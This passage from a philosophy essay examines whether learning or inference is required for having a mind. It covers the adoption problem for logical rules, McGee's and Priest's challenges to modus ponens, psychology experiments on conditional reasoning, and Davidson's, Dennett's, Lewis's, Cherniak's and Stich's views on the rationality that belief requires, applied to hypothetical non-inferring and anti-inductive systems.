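- *Fundamentality*: with some principles, the inference that uses the principle as a premise is itself an instance of the principle, so only somebody who already infers by it can make that inference.
- *Logical Choice*: people can rationally adopt any logical principle, including the fundamental ones.

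If the first three are true, nobody can rationally adopt a fundamental principle, so Logical Choice is false. At least one of the four must therefore be false.

Suki Finn gives up Logical Choice. Finn thinks that people can adopt every logical rule except modus ponens and the step from "all" to a particular case.

Others give up Fundamentality because they think something simpler than logical inference can take its place. Corine Besson thinks this is the ability to recognise that two patterns are the same. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the problem does not arise for the rules that matter in real debates about revising logic. They think anyone who speaks a language and can make some kind of basic inference already has the skills to adopt a formal rule.

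Giving up Inference Dependence is harder, because an accepted principle must then change a person's reasoning without serving as a premise in it. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the "Adoption Problem" and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, suggest how this could happen. A tennis player decides to come to the net on first serves and stay back on second serves, then acts on that decision throughout the match without inferring each time what it requires. They still find that some principles cannot be adopted. Harry has to understand the word "all" in the rule about universal statements. If his understanding of "all" doesn't already allow him to move to particular cases, he won't learn to from the statement of the rule. If it does, he is only noticing a commitment he already had.

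The remaining option is to give up the second half of Rationality, which requires the change to come from accepting the principle. Timothy Williamson does this, arguing that people gradually develop dispositions to infer in new ways, as they do when they take up a new scientific theory. Devitt and Roberts also give it up, and their account is the most relevant to machines.

### Rules in the wiring

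Devitt and Roberts treat inference as a skill, like typing or riding a bicycle. Knowing facts about a skill is different from having it, and psychologists generally agree that people store the two kinds of knowledge differently.

Devitt and Roberts give the example of an old-fashioned mechanical calculator, whose rules are embodied but not represented. Its wheels and levers carry out the steps of a method of addition, but no statement of the method is stored in the machine. A modern computer has embodied rules too, but it also applies rules written in its memory. They distinguish both machines from an object that only behaves as if a rule governed it. They think the evidence favours the calculator as a model of human skills, including reasoning, but acknowledge that psychologists still know little about how skills work.

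This account explains why a lecture on logic doesn't help Harry. Reading about the Fosbury flop, the backwards style of high jump, doesn't enable anyone to do it either. A jumper has to practise following the instructions until the movements become automatic.

Harry can't train himself in the same way, though. If he told himself to infer a particular case from any general statement he believes, he would draw endless useless conclusions and often miss the ones he needed. He needs an instruction to draw a conclusion about a particular thing when he wants to know about it and believes a general statement that covers it. But this instruction is both general and conditional, so following it requires the kind of inference he lacks.

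Harry could hire a coach. The coach waits until Harry believes that all the animals in a film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and wants to know whether Alex talks. The coach then tells him to infer that Alex talks. After enough examples, Harry starts to make such inferences unprompted. Birman's definition of adoption excludes training, because accepting the principle must be the only reason for the change in how someone infers. Devitt and Roberts reply that nobody could learn touch-typing if training were excluded.

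Coaching still requires a pupil who can reason a little. Harry has to understand that the coach wants him to infer the conclusion from the premises, not merely associate it with them, and he can understand this because he already makes other inferences. Devitt and Roberts say that a pupil without that understanding could not be taught. An engineer could repair the non-inferring system by installing the missing process, but the system would not have learned the rule from anyone.

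### How much of the rule is enough

Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, argues that people can adopt any familiar rule of logic, even by reasoning from a statement of it. The process resembles learning how a knight moves in chess, where a beginner first recalls the rule and counts squares, but after many repetitions sees the legal moves at once. A learner *uses* a rule, in Nava's sense, only at this later stage, when they reach the conclusion in a single mental step. Before that, they reach it by applying other rules to a written statement of the new one.

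Nava applies this to modus ponens. Imagine a reasoner, Irene, who uses modus ponens only with simple conditionals, which have no other conditional inside them. She accepts "A" and "if A, then if B then C", but she can't get to "if B then C". She then accepts a statement of the full rule, and applying it to this case gives her:

If "A" is true and "if A, then if B then C" is true, then "if B then C" is true.

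This sentence quotes some conditionals but is itself a simple conditional. Her limited version of modus ponens therefore works on it, and she concludes that "if B then C" is true. From this she infers that if B then C. After enough examples, she no longer needs the intermediate steps and has the full rule.

Her limited version could have been even more limited. Nava shows that certain restricted versions of modus ponens can be restricted repeatedly, each time leaving enough to recover the whole rule. There is no smallest general form of the rule that a learner must have. A finite collection of inferences is sufficient if it is large and varied enough.

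Nava concedes that somebody who had no part of a basic rule, and no equivalent for it, could not adopt new rules in this way. The non-inferring system is in that position. Besson's pattern recognition would not help it, because even if it recognised a pattern, it would have no process for producing a new sentence as a result. Philosophers on every side of the adoption problem can therefore agree that no argument would start this system reasoning, although they disagree about learners who already have some relevant ability.

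### Four ways of having a rule

"Harry accepts modus ponens" could mean several things. He might *believe that modus ponens is valid*, which is an opinion about a rule. He might *accept its instances*, agreeing to the conclusion whenever he accepts the premises. He might *behave as if he followed it*. Or he might *embody* it, meaning that his brain carries it out.

Two of these questions are easy to answer for a mechanical calculator that adds. It embodies the rule of addition, and it has no opinion about whether the rule is correct. Whether it "accepts" that 7 and 5 make 12 is less clear. It does if accepting means displaying the right digits, but if accepting means believing, we would first have to know whether calculators have beliefs.

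A system can behave as if it applied a rule without embodying that rule. A printed table of sums, for example, gives the same answer to 7 plus 5 as a calculator, but the table does no addition. If we saw only answers within the table's range, we couldn't tell which of the two had produced them. We would have to ask for a sum beyond that range or look inside.

The calculator doesn't embody modus ponens in any obvious way, since it doesn't store conditionals. A very short computer program can embody it. The program searches a list for a sentence and a conditional whose "if" part is that sentence, adds the "then" part to the list, and starts again. If we gave the non-inferring system this program, it would conclude that the street is wet. Few people would say that this gave it a mind. Embodying modus ponens is therefore probably not enough for having a mind, and the next question is whether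 it is necessary.

### Philosophers who deny modus ponens

Some people with perfectly good minds believe that modus ponens is invalid. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, used the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

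If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe this, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win.

Suppose the chances of winning are 70 per cent for Reagan, 28 for Carter and 2 for Anderson. The first premise is certain, because Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans, and the second has a probability of 72 per cent. But if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson's chance is 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent.

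Logicians often use a simpler "if", called the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second false. On that reading, "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" means only that one of the two will win. It then has a probability of 72 per cent, and modus ponens is valid. McGee thinks that this is not what "if" ordinarily means. Most people would move freely from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B then C". McGee proves that, given some standard assumptions, any conditional that allows this move and obeys modus ponens is logically indistinguishable from the material one. He gives up modus ponens for conditionals that contain other conditionals, but still thinks it valid for simple ones.

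*From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* compares a slightly modified version of the puzzle to a large lottery. A person who believes whatever is probable enough will believe of each ticket that it will lose, but won't believe that all the tickets will lose. On this view, the election case is another sign that beliefs held because they are highly probable don't always combine logically, and McGee need not have blamed modus ponens.

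Defenders of the Logic of Paradox, a system associated with the philosopher Graham Priest, reject modus ponens for another reason. They hold that some sentences, such as "this sentence is false", are both true and false. Let A be such a sentence and let B be a sentence that is only false. The material conditional "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so it is true here. The premises A and "if A then B" are therefore both true, but the conclusion B is not.

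McGee and Priest both disbelieve unrestricted modus ponens but accept the great majority of its instances. Nava points out that nobody who proposes a serious alternative logic wants to abandon modus ponens altogether. When catching a train, McGee or Priest would behave as if they followed the unrestricted rule, but this doesn't show which rule their brains embody. If Devitt and Roberts are right about skills, changing one's mind about a rule doesn't immediately change the reasoning that the rule describes. McGee's brain might still carry out unrestricted modus ponens, with McGee rejecting an occasional result on reflection, or it might have worked by a more limited rule all along.

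So Hallquist is right, in at least one sense, that some minds do not recognise modus ponens. But McGee would follow an ordinary proof in arithmetic as well as anyone, so he is not the kind of mind Hallquist needed for his argument.

### What people accept in experiments

Psychologists usually test modus ponens together with three other forms of argument. *Modus tollens*, which is also valid, is the inference from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "the street is not wet" to "it is not raining". The other two are fallacies. It is a mistake to conclude that it is raining because the street is wet, or that the street is not wet because it is not raining, since somebody may have washed the street.

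According to *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025), most people accept both valid forms, and more accept modus ponens than modus tollens, but many also accept the fallacies. Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird (2019) combined 39 experiments, with 2,378 participants, that had recorded how each person responded to all four forms. The most common pattern, at 42 per cent overall, was to accept all four. Far fewer people accepted only the two valid forms: 18 per cent when they judged a conclusion supplied by the experimenter, 21 per cent when they chose from several, and 12 per cent when they had to produce their own. Adding these people to those who accepted all four forms gives at least 57 per cent who accepted both modus ponens and modus tollens in each kind of task. The figures may be higher, because some people may have accepted both valid forms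 and one of the fallacies.

Accepting all four forms is not good evidence that a person follows modus ponens. A person who read "if" as "if and only if" would accept all four, and so would a person who agreed with whatever was on the page.

Ruth Byrne's experiments, reported in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (Byrne, 1989), showed that an added premise can lead people to reject modus ponens. Some participants read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Virtually all of them accepted the conclusion that she will study late in the library. Others also read that if the library stays open, she will study late there. Only 38 per cent of them accepted the same conclusion, according to *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. Neth and Beller (1999) replicated and extended the effect in *How Knowledge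 Interferes with Reasoning*.

In logic, adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid, so 62 per cent of the second group did not accept a valid conclusion. Byrne took this as evidence that the mind has no built-in rule of modus ponens. Supporters of such a rule replied that it applies only when people accept the premises, and that the extra sentence gives them a reason to doubt one. Bonnefon and Hilton interpret the sentence about the library as a precondition, so that the woman will study there if she has an essay, provided that the library is open. This interpretation is supported by the fact that people still accept the conclusion when the extra sentence instead gives her another reason to study, such as an exam.

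The experiment shows that sensible people refuse some instances of modus ponens because they have understood the situation, but it doesn't show whether people embody the rule. The short program described earlier would have concluded that the woman was in the library even if the library was locked.

People, unlike the program, can also give up a premise rather than accept what follows from it. Somebody who believes that all ravens are black and sees what looks like a white one may give up the general belief instead of concluding that the bird is black. The philosopher Gilbert Harman used this kind of case to argue that rules about what follows from what are not instructions about what to believe.

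### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Thinking about rain might lead someone to conclude that the street is wet, or it might remind them of a holiday in Wales. Only the first is an inference. To separate the two, Paul Boghossian proposed in *What Is Inference?* (2014) that people infer only if they take their premises to support their conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this.

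This sounds right for a juror weighing testimony, but it may restart the Tortoise's regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief, then it is Carroll's sentence C, and the thinker must still get from A, B and C to Z. If that step is also an inference, the thinker must take A, B and C to support Z, and that further belief is D.

Boghossian and Wright describe the same problem in terms of rules. Suppose that to infer is to follow a rule, and that to follow a rule is to infer from a statement of it what to do in the present case. Then every inference would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever complete one. One of these two assumptions must be false.

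Boghossian stopped the regress by treating rule-following as a basic mental capacity that cannot be analysed further, but this gives us no way to find out whether the short program has that capacity. Devitt and Roberts reject the condition. In their view, premises are a person's reasons for a conclusion simply because of their place in a rule-governed process, and the person doesn't need to also think that the premises support it.

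One can also keep the condition but treat "taking" as a disposition. A person who takes the rain to support the conclusion that the street is wet will normally become less sure of that conclusion on learning that it is not raining. A disposition is not another premise, so no regress begins. A dog can meet this version of the condition if it runs to the door when it sees the lead and comes back when the lead goes into a drawer. The short program fails, because "the street is wet" stays on its list even if somebody deletes "it is raining". But a few more lines of code would make it remove conclusions that had lost their support, and it would then meet the condition too. On this reading, taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another part of what a system embodies.

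Some of the disagreement is about the word "inference". Many philosophers reserve it for reflectively drawing a conclusion from statements one takes to support it, while some biologists say single cells infer the structure of their surroundings (Laukaityte and Colombo, *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*).

### What a mind could be required to have

Believing that modus ponens is valid can't be a condition of having a mind, because McGee and two-year-olds have minds and don't believe it. Devitt and Roberts note that our ancestors embodied rules of inference for millions of years before the ancient Greeks stated any. Accepting every instance of modus ponens can't be a condition either, because most people who read about the library have minds and don't accept every instance.

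A test that requires a system to behave as if it followed the rule is too strict if it allows no exceptions, for the same reason. If it allows exceptions, it is too easy, because a large enough printed list of answers would pass.

This leaves embodiment as the only plausible candidate, but it would be a mistake to require modus ponens. McGee may embody only a limited form of it, and Nava's result makes it hard to say how much of the rule a mind would need, at least if the purpose is to learn new rules. A system could also do without conditionals. It could store "either it is not raining or the street is wet" and, on learning that it is raining, rule out the first possibility. It would reach the same conclusion by a different rule, and it would be strange to deny that it has a mind for that reason.

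A more reasonable requirement is that the system embody *some* transition from one content to another that generally leads from truths to truths. The word "generally" is needed to include induction, since any inductive step can lead from truths to a falsehood. A test that counted only deduction would exclude an animal that learned where to find water but never deduced anything.

This argument works by elimination, so it shows only that embodying some such transition is the best of the four candidates. Someone who thinks a creature could have a mind by feeling pain, without drawing any conclusions, will reject all four. The requirement also leaves a hard case, a system that responds to what its sentences mean but always reasons badly, concluding from every wet street that it must be raining and never correcting itself. It makes transitions from one content to another, but many of them lead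 to falsehoods. Whether it has beliefs depends on how much rationality belief requires.

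## Theories on which having beliefs requires some rationality

Some philosophers think that anything that reasons badly enough has no beliefs. They would doubt that a system that infers rain from every wet street has any beliefs, even bad ones about the weather. Their view gives us an argument that none of the three test systems has beliefs.

### An argument in five steps

1. Anything that has a mind has beliefs.
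2. A system has beliefs only if an observer who knew enough about it could interpret it as having them.
3. An observer can interpret a system as having beliefs only if it mostly moves from one belief to another in rational ways.
4. The trivial-prior system, the anti-inductive system and the non-inferring system do not mostly do this.
5. Therefore none of the three has a mind.

The conclusion follows from the first four steps, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. "Mostly" has to mean the same thing in steps 3 and 4. If it sets a high standard, human beings may not meet it either, and if it sets a low one, some of the test systems may meet it.

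Step 1 is false if a creature could have a mind by feeling pain without believing anything. The other steps are about belief itself.

### Beliefs that no observer could find

Step 2 comes from interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be best explained as having them. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) contrasts this with a kind of realism on which having a belief is like having a virus, which is either in the body or not, whatever anyone can tell from outside. A realist might say that the non-inferring system believes it is raining because the sentence "it is raining" is in its memory.

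But a library also contains the sentence "the earth is flat", and the library doesn't believe it. Realists have to explain what makes a stored sentence a belief, and they usually appeal to how the system uses it in reasoning and action. That condition is much like step 3 but doesn't mention an interpreter, so rejecting step 2 may not be enough for the test systems to count as having beliefs.

Some accounts of belief do not require any rationality. Bertrand Russell thought that to believe something is to have it in mind with a feeling of assent. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, discusses a public version, on which people believe exactly the statements they would affirm. It would count a non-inferring system as believing that it is raining if the system answers "yes" when asked whether it is. Cherniak objects that we could not use this theory to predict anything a believer will do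 except what it will say. If a man sincerely affirmed that his house was on fire and that he wanted to live, the theory would give us no more reason to expect him to leave than to go back to sleep.

In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels defend a view related to Russell's. They argue that people experience their beliefs as feelings of conviction, which they know by introspection, and that no degree of irrationality rules out having them. If so, we can't tell from the descriptions of the three systems whether they have beliefs, because the descriptions include nothing about feelings.

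### Davidson on ketches and guns

Donald Davidson did the most to connect belief with rationality. He asked how someone could work out what a stranger believes and what the stranger's words mean from behaviour alone. This is difficult because working out either requires knowing the other. In an example from 1974, you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend admires the "yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is better.

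You choose this reading by following the *principle of charity*, on which interpreters should prefer readings that make people mostly right and mostly consistent. W. V. O. Quine had already applied the principle to translation. If a linguist's dictionary translates villagers as saying "it is raining and it is not raining", the linguist should suspect a mistake in the dictionary before concluding that the villagers are contradicting themselves.

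Davidson thought that interpreting someone requires charity, because he thought a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs, a view called *holism*. To believe that a gun is loaded, for example, you must also believe that a gun is a weapon and that it is a fairly lasting physical object. Davidson gave no fixed list of these other beliefs, but he thought there had to be a great many. If we keep removing connections, at some point we no longer have any reason to say that the person has beliefs about guns, even very strange ones.

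It is less clear how much rationality this requires. Davidson wrote that interpreters must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency". He also doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak thinks Davidson's view demands perfect rationality, and that people's preferences are sometimes inconsistent.

### Dennett's thermostat and lectern

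Dennett turned interpretation into a method of prediction called the *intentional stance*. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts much of the thing's behaviour, the thing is a believer in the fullest sense.

The obvious worry is that everything will qualify as having beliefs. Dennett's own example is the lectern he was speaking from. We could predict that it will keep still by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we chose that belief and desire to match what we already knew it would do, so the intentional stance gave us no new prediction.

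A thermostat is a harder case, because we can predict that it will turn on the boiler by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepts this but points out that the belief has little content. The same device would regulate the level of a water tank if it were connected to one, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. We could let it see people shivering and hear complaints, teach it some geography, and have it buy fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit it, and its states would be more definitely about the temperature of this room. Dennett finds no point in this process where real belief begins.

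Other theories do deny beliefs to some simple systems. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", on which a system has beliefs only if attributing them unites behaviour that no single physical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. What unites them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat fails the condition because its switching has one simple mechanical explanation.

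The robots and animals that pass such tests need not be perfectly rational. Dennett recommends first assuming that a system believes everything its beliefs imply, then weakening that assumption as circumstances require.

### Lewis on what a believer must be like

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis took up a problem similar to Davidson's, but allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about the person being interpreted, Karl. These facts do not settle what Karl believes if his beliefs and desires only have to fit his behaviour. Karl might stand under a tree because he wants to be dry and believes that it is raining and the tree will keep him dry, or because he wants to be soaked and believes that water collects under trees. Lewis therefore required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and that they be roughly the ones he ought to have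 given the life he has led.

Lewis later gave a separate argument from the meaning of the word "belief", which Smithies and colleagues set out and then attack. Theoretical words get their meaning from the theories that use them. To be a gluon, for example, is to do what gluons do according to particle physics. "Belief" belongs to the everyday theory we all use to predict one another. According to this theory, people's beliefs respond to what they see and lead them to act sensibly. So it is part of the meaning of the word that believers have at least what Lewis calls "a modicum of rationality".

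Lewis also argued, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), that charity applies to people's priors, or inductive biases, as well as to their conclusions. An interpreter should presume that a person who has seen many green emeralds expects more green ones, not more grue ones. If two interpretations fit Karl's behaviour equally well, the interpreter should reject the one on which he expects the opposite of whatever has happened.

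### Cherniak's minimum

Cherniak's version of step 3 is the weakest that has any content. Cherniak considers three standards for how many of the conclusions that would help it act a believer must draw: none, all or some.

If a believer need not draw any inferences from their beliefs, we can't predict anything from what they believe. Cherniak imagines a person who supposedly believes "if it rains, then the dam will break" and "it is raining", and who also believes they are standing below the dam and does not want to drown. If this person never concludes that the dam will break, the two supposed beliefs can never give them a reason to run, though they might run on a whim.

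If a believer must draw every consequence of its beliefs, nobody believes anything. Every belief has infinitely many consequences, and most are too long to state in a lifetime. Requiring only the useful consequences is still too demanding. When Cherniak was writing, many mathematicians had wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and none had found out. Nobody concluded that they did not really accept the axioms. Even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would have limits, and it would be foolish to use those resources to check every consequence during an emergency, such as a dam breaking.

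A believer must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the sound conclusions that would seem useful to it. It must also remove some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs.

In a 1986 book, he added an argument from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The simplest way to check whether a set of sentences is consistent is to list every combination of true and false for its basic parts. With 100 basic parts there are about 10^30 combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist for many sets of sentences, but nobody has found one that is fast for all of them. For sentences that use "all" and "some" freely, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method works in every case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded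 Agents* reports that some philosophers have concluded that people aren't even obliged to be completely consistent.

"Some" rationality is a vague requirement, and Dennett had already asked how anyone could choose a standard below perfection. He compared setting one to adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. Cherniak answers that the standard depends on the creature's psychology. Suppose a woman believes that her landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet, and also that she is playing the trumpet. If she has both beliefs in mind at once, she should infer that her landlord will be angry, but missing the connection is a much smaller fault if they come to mind on different days.

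Cherniak also requires that a believer not do too many things that make no sense given its beliefs. If it only had to do some things that suited its beliefs, a creature that moved at random would eventually qualify for any beliefs we assigned it. A system that always reasoned badly, such as the one that misreads every wet street, would fail both requirements.

### Stich's lemonade stand

People reason badly in ways that psychologists can predict. In one task, four cards show A, B, 1 and 2, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check that every card with an A has a 1 on its back, you have to turn over the A and the 2. Only five of the 128 university students in one group got a version of this task right. In another experiment, people read about a woman called Linda, who had campaigned for social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller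 and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

According to Smithies and colleagues, these results refute only the claim that having beliefs requires perfect rationality. People are approximately rational in a fairly wide range of cases according to every current theory in the psychology of reasoning, even the most pessimistic.

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, Stich (2011) objects that we explain people's mistakes by describing what they believe. His objection doesn't depend on how often people make mistakes. In one example, an astronaut sends a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid that he could see through the window. This ordinary explanation would make no sense if having beliefs meant believing everything that follows from them. Stich also describes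 a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. He assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett discusses a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass and gives a customer 11 cents change from a quarter. When the customer points this out, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush and hand over two cents, because we assume that he thought the change was right, doesn't want to cheat and can see that 25 minus 12 is 13. These expectations treat him as rational. The mistake itself is harder to describe. He may have believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, and Dennett doubts that there has to be an answer as to which. In *True Believers* he says much the same about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory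 beliefs.

This reply is reasonable but involves a large concession. The boy has plenty of beliefs despite his mistake, so the rationality that belief requires must be compatible with many such mistakes. Stich thinks Dennett would do better to say so openly, by starting with a description of believers who have limited memory and reasoning. Dennett sometimes says this, but insists that what we learn about human failings adds to a basic framework that assumes rationality.

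Dennett has also argued that evolution should favour creatures that believe truths. Stich replies that it favours useful beliefs. An animal that avoids every food similar to one that once made it ill will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but may live longer because of them.

Stich's own account of belief leaves out rationality. When we say that somebody believes it is raining, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining", and the similarity depends partly on what they would infer from that state. We can make sense of mistakes we might make ourselves, but we struggle with someone like Otto, a factory worker in one of Stich's examples, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says he remembered the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody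 would accept this excuse. We would look for a hidden motive, and if we found none, we would begin to doubt that our ordinary notions of belief and desire applied to him.

### The three systems again

Otto failed once to apply a rule he knew to the case in front of him, whereas the non-inferring system fails every time. It cannot meet even Cherniak's minimum, since it never draws any conclusion that would help it. In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak (1981) holds that very little of what is true of human reasoning must be true of every agent, but that every agent must be able to make some inferences. Dennett, in a passage that Stich quotes, likewise says that the set of steps a believer takes from one belief to another "cannot be empty". The system also fails Stich's own standard, because it infers nothing from "it is raining", while we infer a great deal.

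Cherniak counts doing what suits your beliefs and desires, because of them, as concluding that it is worth doing, even in a small child without language. The system might seem to escape if somebody connected it to an umbrella stand, so that it handed out an umbrella whenever its memory contained "it is raining". But if we have good reason to say that the machine acts on its beliefs and desires, then it makes inferences and is no longer an example of a non-inferring system.

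Smithies and colleagues report that Lewis later applied his requirement to communities, not to each member, so a member that cannot infer could still have beliefs. If a factory made thousands of working reasoners and one that could not infer, the faulty one might store "it is raining" in the same kind of state as the others, and in them that state does what a belief should do. Lewis could say that the faulty one believes it is raining, much as a heart that has stopped is still a heart. This exception would not cover a database that nobody ever meant to reason, because there are no working reasoners of its kind. Smithies and colleagues also imagine whole communities of wildly irrational believers, which Lewis's revised requirement would still exclude.

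The trivial-prior system does much better against Cherniak's minimum standard of rationality. Its probabilities are consistent, and it makes sound and useful inferences when it works out the chances for the monkey's urn. Cherniak deliberately leaves open whether a believer must be capable of induction, so his minimum does not exclude the system.

Dennett's test gives different results for different versions of the system. If it only displays "1/2" whatever happens, it is like Dennett's lectern, and calling it a believer doesn't help us predict anything new. If it can answer questions about the urn and bet on the answers, the intentional stance becomes useful. We may first expect it to bet on heads after thirty heads in a row, since Laplace's rule then makes another head 97 per cent likely. When it treats the two sides as equally good bets, we can reinterpret it as being certain that the coin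 is fair, and this interpretation will fit everything else it does.

This works because the failure concerns only a coin or an urn. If a system had a trivial prior about *everything* it observes, seeing a wall would give it no reason to expect a wall there a moment later. It could not expect a gun to last until the next glance, so by Davidson's standard it would be hard to say it had any beliefs about guns or walls.

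There are likewise two cases of the anti-inductive system. If it expects reversals only when it watches one urn, it behaves just like somebody who is certain that a ball of the opposite colour goes in after every draw, and people hold stranger beliefs than that. If it expects reversals everywhere, then the longer the floor has held, the less it expects the floor to keep holding. We could still predict what it will do. In 1983 Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett suggested that we should call people irrational only when we can explain what they are doing instead of reasoning well, and here a single formula explains it. Dennett could reply that we are now predicting the system from its design, as we might predict an alarm clock. But "it thinks that whatever has happened often is less likely to happen again" seems to be a clear description of a very foolish believer.

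Step 4 is therefore true of the non-inferring system. It is false of the other two if their peculiarity is limited to coins and urns, unless we set the standard so high that the people who misjudged Linda also fail. If the peculiarity extends to everything, Davidson and Lewis have good reason to say that step 4 is true, but it is unclear whether it is true by Cherniak's minimum.

### A predictor with an inverter

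Charity also creates a difficulty for the idea of an anti-inductive believer. An ordinary predictor that follows Laplace's rule gives red a probability of 4/5 after three red balls. If a component attached to its output subtracts every probability from one, the display reads "red: 1/5". After any series of draws, the modified system's prediction for the next ball will exactly match that of the opposite-colour urn.

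An observer who sees only these predictions can interpret them in at least three ways. The device may expect reversals. It may be an ordinary learner that uses "red" to mean white, like the friend who says "yawl". Or it may be an ordinary learner whose numbers show how *unlikely* each colour is. Lewis and Davidson would tell the observer to prefer one of the last two readings. If such a reading were always available, nobody would have to call a system anti-inductive.

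It isn't always possible, because the three kinds of device give different answers when asked, after three reds, how likely it is that the next *two* balls will both be red.

| How the device works | Next ball red | Next two both red |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite-colour urn | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| Laplace's rule with the colour names exchanged | 1/5 | 1/15 |
| Laplace's rule with every number subtracted from one | 1/5 | 1/3 |

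For the opposite-colour urn, the probability of "both red" is 1/5 × 1/6. If the colour names are exchanged, "both red" means both white, so Laplace's rule gives 1/5 × 1/3. If the device subtracts from one, it calculates 4/5 × 5/6 = 2/3 and then displays 1/3.

If the device answers 1/5 for one red and 1/3 for two reds, the answers cannot both be probabilities, because two reds can't be more likely than one. People make the same mistake in the Linda problem, so a single answer of this kind might be a slip. But if the device consistently gives such answers, and they all make sense when subtracted from one, it is clearly more charitable to read them as measuring unlikeliness. An answer of 1/30 for two reds counts against that reading, because the device would then be giving two reds a 29/30 chance and one red only 4/5. Taking "red" to mean white doesn't help either, since the device would still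 think that one white ball made another less likely. Neither change of meaning turns this device into an ordinary learner, so the observer should accept that it expects reversals.

Observing other kinds of behaviour also helps rule out rival interpretations. If the device says "the last ball was red" whenever the last ball was red, it is much less plausible that it uses "red" to mean white. Dennett borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions.

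Bets are useful too, but they raise the problem of Karl and the tree again. If the device bets on white after three reds, it may expect white and want the prize, or expect red and want to lose. Offering it the prize outright, with no ball to predict, helps to separate the two, because a device that wanted to lose would turn the prize down.

We can also open the device and trace how it uses the numbers. Suppose we find the 4/5 in one component and the subtraction just before the display. If the device uses the 4/5 to choose its bets, it expects red, and its display is like a fuel gauge connected backwards. If it uses the 1/5 for its bets and plans, the 1/5 functions as a probability and the 4/5 is only a step in the calculation. Containing an ordinary learner's arithmetic is therefore not enough to make the device an ordinary learner.

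If the device only displays one number before each draw, we can't ask it about two balls or offer it a bet, and it doesn't use the number for anything else. Dennett would say that when two interpretations work equally well and no other works better, there may be no fact about which is correct. A realist might still choose one by asking what the designer meant the display to show, but that would tell us about the designer's beliefs rather than the device's.

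## Definitions of mind based on experience, representation or control

The argument that none of the three test systems has a mind assumed that anything with a mind has beliefs. People who think that feeling pain is enough to have a mind will reject that assumption, and so will many who define a mind by what its states are about or by what it can cause. Their definitions don't use learning or inference as the test.

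### Experience

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, though people can't imagine it, and nothing it is like to be a brick. Nagel was writing about conscious states, but his phrase also gives a definition of mind, on which a thing has a mind if and only if there is something it is like to be that thing.

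Imagine an animal that feels pain whenever something burns it but never learns or infers anything. The hundredth burn hurts as much as the first, and the animal still doesn't avoid fire. If it really suffers, it is very hard to deny that it has a mind, so neither learning nor inference can be necessary for having one.

An animal that feels pain but can't learn may never have existed, since pain is much less useful to a creature that can't learn from it. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed that an open-ended kind of associative learning is a sign that a group of animals has evolved consciousness. But they don't present it as a requirement, and an animal might lose the ability to learn and still feel pain.

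The experience definition has more trouble with things that think but feel nothing. Suppose visitors from another planet trade with us, prove theorems, keep their promises and out-argue us, and we somehow discover that they have no experiences. By this definition, they have no minds. A defender can accept this and say that the visitors only process information. People who find that answer absurd must think that something other than experience can make a mind.

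The definition doesn't settle whether the three test systems have minds. Their descriptions don't mention experience, and inspecting their mechanisms wouldn't help without an agreed theory of which mechanisms produce experience.

### Representation

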